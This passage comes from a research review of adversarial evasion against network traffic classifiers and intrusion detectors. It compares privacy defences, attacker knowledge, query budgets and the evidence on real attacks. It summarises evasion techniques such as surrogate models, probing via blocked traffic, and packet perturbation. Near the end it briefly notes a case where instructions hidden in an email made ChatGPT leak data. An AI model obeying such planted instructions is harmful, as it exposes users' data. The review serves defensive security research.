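Shan and colleagues also report 16% for blind perturbations, but their figure is the protection success after retraining, which would mean 84% accuracy. Elsewhere in the paper they put it at 76%.

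Retraining on the wrong version of a protection can be just as misleading. DFD protects traffic by lengthening each burst by a random percentage, and in its developers' tests every observer's accuracy was below 15%. Mathews and colleagues point out that those observers had trained on bursts lengthened by one fixed percentage. An observer that trained on the random version and also used timing reached 94.2%.

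### Protections designed for retraining

Mockingbird is designed to make its changes hard to learn. It picks a random recording of another website, makes the user's traffic more like it, and sometimes switches to a new target along the way. It uses a classifier only to check whether the label has changed, so the changes don't follow that classifier's gradients. Retrained observers were still right about half the time, and the defence used 58% more bandwidth.

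For each website, Dolos (developed by Shan and colleagues) prepares a sequence of dummy packets that makes a visit resemble a visit to another site. A secret determines which site that is, from a pool of 400,000. The observer may have the source code and can produce any amount of protected traffic, but only with its own secrets. The most effective countermeasure Shan and colleagues tried was training the classifier on traffic made with many secrets, which raised the observer's accuracy to 13%.

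They also tested an observer who compares 100 visits to one site to find a repeated sequence. The observer succeeded 92% of the time when the dummy packets were the same on every visit, but 5% of the time when Dolos reversed the direction of a random fifth of them. The result holds only if the secret stays hidden, as the noise must in randomised smoothing. In these tests the observer saw only packet directions, not timing, and Mathews and colleagues did not include Dolos in their re-evaluation.

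The protections that did best in that re-evaluation hide information from the observer. TrafficSliver splits a visit across five routes, and an observer on one of them was right 5.4% of the time, but it fails against an internet provider that sees all five. DynaFlow sends packets at nearly constant rates. It limited the observer's accuracy to 38.3% but more than doubled the traffic.

### Five observers of smart devices

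*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) tested one protection against five observers with increasing exposure to it. The protection divides a device's traffic into 10-second windows. After each window, a controller estimates which properties made the device identifiable, then either picks a change for the next window, such as padding, splitting packets or a short delay, or leaves the traffic alone.

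| Observer | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Ordinary traffic only | Protected traffic |
| A1 | Ordinary traffic, plus traffic under one fixed protection | The same fixed protection |
| A2 | Ordinary traffic, plus traffic under the protection being tested | The same protection |
| A3 | The A2 observer, with no further training | A new random run of the adaptive protection |
| A4 | Ordinary traffic, then updates as protected traffic arrives | Protected traffic after each update |

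The next table gives the observers' macro-F1, averaged over five classifiers. This score runs from 0 to 1, combines missed and false identifications, and weights the six device types equally. Lower scores mean better privacy. The controller used its middle setting, which increased the traffic by 5% to 7%.

| Dataset | No protection | A0 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
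| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.832 |

Against A0, the protection seems to work on all three datasets. Against A2, half of the reduction remains on IoT Sentinel, less than a fifth on UNSW and none on CIC-IoT-2022. Against A3, fresh randomness didn't help once the observer had learned the overall pattern. Worae and colleagues ran A4 with two of the classifiers. Its score recovered faster on CIC-IoT-2022, where it rose from 0.821 to 0.898 after about a third of the available protected traffic, than on UNSW, where it rose from 0.793 to 0.807 after all of it.

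A2 has another advantage over A0, because its protected training traffic comes from additional recordings. On CIC-IoT-2022, these recordings add 4,500 windows from three more dates, which may be why A2 scores slightly higher than the observer of unprotected traffic. Giving A0 the same recordings without protection would separate the effect of more data from that of knowing the protection. The protection might then look somewhat better than it does here.

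Retraining also changed which protection worked best. Worae and colleagues compared the controller with three simpler protections, and on every dataset a designer who tested only against A0 would have picked one that was not the best against A2. On UNSW, choosing changes at random was the worst of the four against A0 but beat the controller against A2, scoring 0.796 to the controller's 0.834. Some of the differences between protections are small, and UNSW had only four independent test dates.

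The study's largest reductions in macro-F1, 28.0% to 43.5%, come from observer A0 in a setting with a larger traffic budget. The A2 results are for the middle setting, so they don't show how much of those reductions would remain after retraining.

How well the protection works also depends on what the observer can see, because it changes sizes, timing and packet counts but doesn't hide ports, protocols or endpoints. When observers retrained using those as well, they scored 0.898 on IoT Sentinel, compared with 0.911 without protection, which eliminated most of the privacy that had remained on that dataset.

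### Packets that haven't been sent yet

A threat model for live traffic must also state whether the defender knows what traffic is still to come. Computing an ordinary adversarial example requires the whole input, which for a website visit is available only after the visit ends. Reusing changes from an earlier visit works poorly. When Shan and colleagues applied Mockingbird's changes from one visit to another visit to the same site, the observer mislabelled only 18% of visits.

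Even a defence that has a target pattern ready runs into practical problems on live traffic. Mockingbird has to lengthen bursts, but Mathews and colleagues explain that a relay can't detect the end of a burst without waiting for a pause. These short waits add up over a page load.

Worae and colleagues tested how much advance knowledge helps by letting their controller see each window of traffic before choosing how to change it. This lowered the classifier's macro-F1 by only a further 0.014 to 0.045. The benefit may be small because the controller picks a general kind of change for 10 seconds of traffic, and a device probably behaves much as it did in the previous 10 seconds.

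Knowing later packets in advance helped NetGuise far more, as the earlier comparison with PANTS and Amoeba showed. Wu and colleagues built it for users evading a censor, who need the classifier to label their traffic as a particular allowed application. For a user who only wants privacy, any wrong label is enough. The table shows how often each outcome occurred. The history-only results, for methods that see only earlier packets, are averages over classifiers that decide after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 packets.

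| Method and knowledge | VPN traffic: chosen label | VPN traffic: any wrong label | Mobile apps: chosen label | Mobile apps: any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise, all 30 packets known | 82.0% | 90.1% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| NetGuise, earlier packets only | 33.2% | 56.3% | 5.6% | 41.9% |
| BAP, earlier packets only | 15.5% | 31.3% | 4.1% | 30.2% |

On VPN traffic, NetGuise's best history-only result at any decision point was 37.9%, so averaging doesn't explain the drop. Amoeba, which still received the classifier's answer after every packet, averaged 13.9% on the same traffic for the chosen label.

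BAP is a useful control because its changes don't depend on the flow, so hiding future packets shouldn't affect them. On VPN traffic, it got the chosen label 18.6% of the time after 30 packets, compared with 18.5% in the full-knowledge test. On mobile traffic, its average fell from 22.2% in the full-knowledge test to 4.1%. Shorter decision points may account for some of that fall, but the two mobile tests may also have differed in other ways. Missing knowledge of future packets may therefore not explain all of NetGuise's drop from 81.8% to 5.6%.

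Wu and colleagues treat the full-knowledge results as an upper limit. A live version would have to hold back the first packet until it had all 30, but in many connections the later packets are replies to the earlier ones, so they would never arrive.

### Who moves last when both sides retrain

In Wu and colleagues' test of NetGuise against a retraining classifier, described earlier, the rate at which NetGuise's VPN traffic received the chosen label fell from about 82% to 62.8% after one round. It fell by another 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3 points in the next three rounds, ending at 43.5%. BAP's rate fell from 18.4% to 8.2% after one round and 5.5% after two. That fits Mathews and colleagues' finding that a classifier can easily learn perturbations that don't depend on the traffic they alter.

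Wu and colleagues measure each round just after NetGuise has retrained, which favours the user, whereas Mathews and colleagues let the observer adapt last. Measuring just after the classifier had trained on NetGuise's current output would probably give a rate below 43.5%.

NetGuise also had access to all 30 packets in every round of the contest. The 33.2% figure for a user who knows only earlier packets was measured against a classifier that was never retrained. A real user could know only earlier packets and also face a retrained classifier, a combination Wu and colleagues did not test.

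## What is known about real attackers and deployed detectors

The attackers in the tests so far have had large advantages, such as access to the model's weights, 300,000 outputs from the target model, or knowledge of packets that haven't been sent yet. Tests on recorded traffic can't show whether real attackers have these advantages. The evidence on that question is limited to arguments about how organisations set up their networks, a survey of practitioners, and a few records from companies that run detectors. Little of it concerns network traffic, and much is about phishing pages or spam.

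### What an intruder would need

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, consider an intruder who already controls a machine inside an organisation's network and wants to stay hidden. They list five kinds of power the intruder might have over the detector and judge how realistic each is.

| Power | Possible forms | Judgement |
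|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read access, write access or none | Unlikely, because the data is on protected machines or with the vendor |
| Features | Full, partial or no knowledge | Partial knowledge is realistic |
| Model | Full, partial or no knowledge | Very unlikely |
| Feedback | Unlimited, limited or none | Usually none or limited |
| Changes | To traffic or to feature values | Traffic only, unless the intruder controls the detector |

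An attacker can realistically know some of the features a detector uses, because intrusion detectors resemble one another. For example, an expert can guess that a detector uses the length of a connection or the number of bytes sent.

Feedback is harder to get because each probe adds suspicious traffic that another defence might catch, so a careful intruder would send few probes and spread them over days or weeks. The detector also sends its alerts to an administrator's console, which the intruder can't see. Apruzzese and colleagues allow three exceptions: the detector may be connected to a system that blocks traffic automatically, the intruder may get into the detector's logs, or the intruder may buy the same commercial product and test it in private. The intruder can query a bought copy without limit, but the victim may have configured theirs differently.

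The most realistic attacker therefore changes real traffic, knows some of the features and gets no feedback. Few of the tests in earlier sections model such an attacker, though the random changes that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline come close.

An attacker who knows only some of the features a detector uses can still do damage. An attack of this kind by Aiken and Scott-Hayward cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%, and Apruzzese and colleagues describe it as very realistic. They consider another attack less feasible because it needs feedback, although it evaded a botnet detector almost 80% of the time with dozens of queries. Few of the attacks they found in the literature up to March 2021 changed actual traffic.

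These are expert judgements about typical networks rather than counts of what intruders have obtained. They also depend on where the model runs. Google built a phishing filter into its Chrome browser, so researchers could test as many web pages on it as they liked. They worked out which algorithm and features it used, then lowered one page's phishing score from 0.99 to 0.45. Attackers don't have that kind of access to a detector on a company's own server.

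### What access do deployed systems give?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in one of their projects. They recruited respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities between April and July 2023.

Only 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, described a system open to white-box evasion, in which an outsider can both obtain the model and submit inputs. 34.6% described a system where outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model. A quarter described a system that gave outsiders no access to the training data, inputs, outputs or model.

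| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Most systems therefore allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues found that most of the published black-box attacks they examined needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5% of respondents reported a figure in that range.

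NetMasquerade achieved most of its success within its first 1,000 probes, and about 24% of survey respondents ran systems that would allow that many. At most 17% ran systems that would allow the 300,000 that Amoeba used. But these figures cover AI systems in general. Only 13.7% of respondents worked for cybersecurity companies, and the survey doesn't report results for traffic classifiers separately.

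The survey's questions also don't fit traffic classifiers well. An operator might say that outsiders can't query the classifier, although anyone who sends packets through the network supplies it with inputs, perhaps without seeing the outputs. In the survey, 7.4% of respondents said that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the results. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on transfer attacks for such cases.

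The answers cover only access that respondents knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. Respondents who knew more about AI security didn't report significantly different access from the rest. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may matter more.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. This group was different from Apruzzese's earlier one and included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton.

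A security company provided data from its deep-learning system for detecting phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Pages in a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

This is good evidence that attackers can cause problems for a commercial detector without using gradients, but weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it excluded any malicious page that the detector confidently labelled benign.

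MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a record that probably describes the same pages. According to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of that record, the attackers altered company logos by hand, for example by blurring or cropping them. The altered pages evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the system detected them. In a test of that model alone, they would have counted as successful evasions.

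The Facebook spam detector that Apruzzese and colleagues describe also has several layers. The first layers block bulk attacks, including those that rely on many queries, so few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The system doesn't respond immediately, which makes it hard for a spammer to tell what triggered a block.

Their third case was a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise. A query count therefore doesn't measure the attacker's time, which may matter more.

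None of the three cases involves a traffic classifier, though elShehaby and Matrawy cite the paper to justify their small, undefended detector. An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of using gradients to calculate which changes to try. In the earlier tests, searches of this kind sometimes beat gradient attacks.

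### Tests on commercial traffic detectors

ATLAS also records a test in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tried to evade a deep-learning detector of command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and its operators. AVID's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that they trained a model on data similar to that used for the company's production model, and that it performed about as well. They then altered malicious samples and queried the model until the samples evaded detection.

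According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, the researchers had about 33 million benign and 27 million malicious packet headers from HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages. Their stand-in model caught about 99% of malicious headers and flagged about 0.01% of benign ones. It initially labelled a known malicious header as malicious with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers edited the headers, the detector labelled them benign with more than 80% confidence.

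The test shows that a model with excellent ordinary accuracy can fail on simple edits, but not how often, because neither record gives a success rate or the number of headers tried. The records also don't make clear whether the final samples evaded the production detector or only its stand-in. The researchers had data similar to their company's training set, which an outsider might not have. The detector used header text, so the result may not apply to classifiers that use packet sizes and delays.

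The same team also bypassed a detector for the domain names that botnets generate to find their controllers, according to PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion*. PromptRiskDB marks the phishing case as an incident but both of the team's tests as exercises, so the tests are evidence of what detectors can withstand rather than of what criminals do.

Attacks can also work less well against deployed systems than they do in papers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial image-recognition services were less effective than published success rates of over 95% would suggest, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure those rates.

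### Can an outsider learn the detector's decision?

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that outsiders can't query a detector because only its administrators see the output. An attacker who has taken over the detector could see it too, but would have no need for an elaborate evasion attack.

Liu and colleagues, who developed NetMasquerade, respond that a detector that drops malicious traffic reveals its decision, because the attacker can check whether a reply comes back.

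Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different devices in mind. A sender can observe a detector's decision if it blocks traffic, but not if it only raises alerts. Some commercial products do block traffic, such as a system advertised by Palo Alto Networks that uses deep-learning models to judge suspicious sessions in near real time and block them while they are under way.

But blocking gives imperfect feedback. A probe can fail because of an ordinary firewall rule or a network fault, and the attacker may not know what stopped it. NetMasquerade still worked when Liu and colleagues randomly corrupted some of its feedback. However, a firewall that always blocks a certain kind of probe would give consistently wrong feedback, which repeating the probe wouldn't correct.

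Other traffic classifiers differ in what they reveal, so no single rule about queries fits them all. A censor's classifier blocks traffic, which gives feedback to the people sending it. An eavesdropper who identifies websites from Tor traffic doesn't have to react. In the routing example from the first section, a developer could measure delays to see whether an application had reached the fast path.

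elShehaby and Matrawy do accept that three routes have some practical promise, but they see a catch in each. Blind changes need no knowledge of the model, but can make malicious traffic easier to detect. An attacker can look for indirect signs such as response times, as Ennaji and colleagues propose, but those also vary with the load on the network. The third route is to train a surrogate on similar traffic, but an earlier attack by Debicha and colleagues assumed access to half of the target's training data.

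### Does frequent retraining blunt attacks?

elShehaby and Matrawy also argue that a detector which keeps changing is hard to attack. They trained three detectors on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset: a plain neural network, a convolutional one and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary. They retrained each one daily on a mixture of old and new traffic, without adding any adversarial examples.

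FGSM, PGD and BIM greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors when the attacker had the current model. When the attacker used gradients from the day before, every detector stayed above 90% accuracy, and results were much the same with gradients two days old.

An attack computed on yesterday's model is a transfer attack that uses that model as the surrogate. It could fail because the traffic changed overnight, or because these attacks don't transfer well even between two models trained on the same day's data. To find out which, a tester could train a second model on the first day's data from a different random start and attack it using the first model's gradients. If that attack also failed, new traffic would not be the explanation.

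elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that against a constantly changing detector, a computed attack may be little better than random noise. They didn't test random noise, so that remains a conjecture. They also describe their attacker as having the strongest capabilities, but this is true only on the first day. Afterwards the attacker has an outdated model and doesn't adapt.

An attacker who does adapt needs time, so probing speed matters. At one probe a minute, 1,000 probes take about 17 hours, so an attacker could finish before a daily update. At one every ten minutes, they take about a week, and the detector would change several times before the attacker finished. Daily retraining should therefore help most against attackers who must probe slowly to avoid notice. But what an attacker learns may remain useful after an update. NetGuise still worked fairly often after four rounds against a retraining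 classifier, though NetGuise also retrained in each round.

### The worst case or a realistic one

Jin and Apostolaki, who developed PANTS, believe that secrecy is not a defence and that operators need to know the worst case. Miller and colleagues argued in 2019 that an attacker with full white-box knowledge is effectively an insider, who should also have to get past other defences. Apruzzese and colleagues made the related point in 2021 that an intruder who controls the detector has more direct ways to do harm than disguising traffic.

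The insider argument is strong when the only copy of the model is on a guarded server, but weaker when copies exist elsewhere, because an attacker can study a copy without access to the victim's network. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.7% of respondents had made their model publicly available. An attacker who breaks into a vendor could also obtain a model that protects many customers.

Attackers may also not need the real weights. When Wu and colleagues ran PANTS on a surrogate model, it still succeeded more than half the time. Keeping the weights secret protects a classifier less if a surrogate works nearly as well, although the attacker still needs suitable data to train one.

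The case for realistic testing is partly economic. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* points out that attackers choose the cheapest method that works and that defenders should spend first on the likeliest threats. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. However, of 1,549 papers at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning, and only three of those gave a cost in dollars.

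The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the tests serve different purposes. A worst-case test shows how much depends on keeping the model secret, and a realistic test helps an operator decide what to fix first. MITRE ATLAS's recommendations include hardening the model, restricting access to it, limiting queries and making its outputs less precise. Of these, only hardening makes the model itself harder to fool. A white-box test does not measure the benefit of the other three, while a black-box test with a small query budget assumes that they work.

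The disagreement matters in practice when a defence helps against one kind of attacker but hurts against the other, or when it requires so many resources that the operator must give up something else. The operator would then need an estimate of how often secrecy fails, which none of these studies provides.

### What a lack of reports can show

A successful evasion leaves the detector silent, so the victim may never learn that it happened. For an evasion to become a public report, someone must notice the intrusion by other means, work out that the attacker had disguised the traffic, and publish the finding. The expected number of reports is

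$$E = N \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{traced}} \times p_{\text{published}}$$

where N is the number of successful evasions and each probability applies to the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose there were 1,000 evasions, victims noticed 5% of them, investigators traced the method in 10% of those, and companies published 10% of the results. The expected number of reports would be 0.5. If the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no reports at all would be about 61%. These figures are invented, but they show that an empty record is compatible with a great many evasions.

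Investigators do not routinely look for altered traffic, which weakens the absence of reports as evidence that attacks are rare. The absence is better evidence that attacks which often fail are rare, because failures leave traces. The records therefore probably over-represent clumsy attackers, which may be one reason the known cases look so simple.

Public catalogues also reflect what people choose to test and report, so the number of cases of each kind doesn't measure how common each attack is. Some newer cases in MITRE ATLAS, for example, concern AI assistants, including one in which researchers hid instructions in an email to make ChatGPT leak data.

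In their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is missing and call it a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is impossible to supply. They concede that real attackers may compute gradients, and call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

Operators could start with intrusions they found by other means, such as antivirus software on an infected machine. They could check how the traffic detector labelled the traffic at the time, which would give a miss rate that doesn't depend on the detector's own alarms. They could then compare the missed flows with ordinary traffic from the same malware to see whether someone had reshaped them. It would still be hard to tell how the attacker chose the changes, because a lucky guess and a gradient calculation can produce the same packets.
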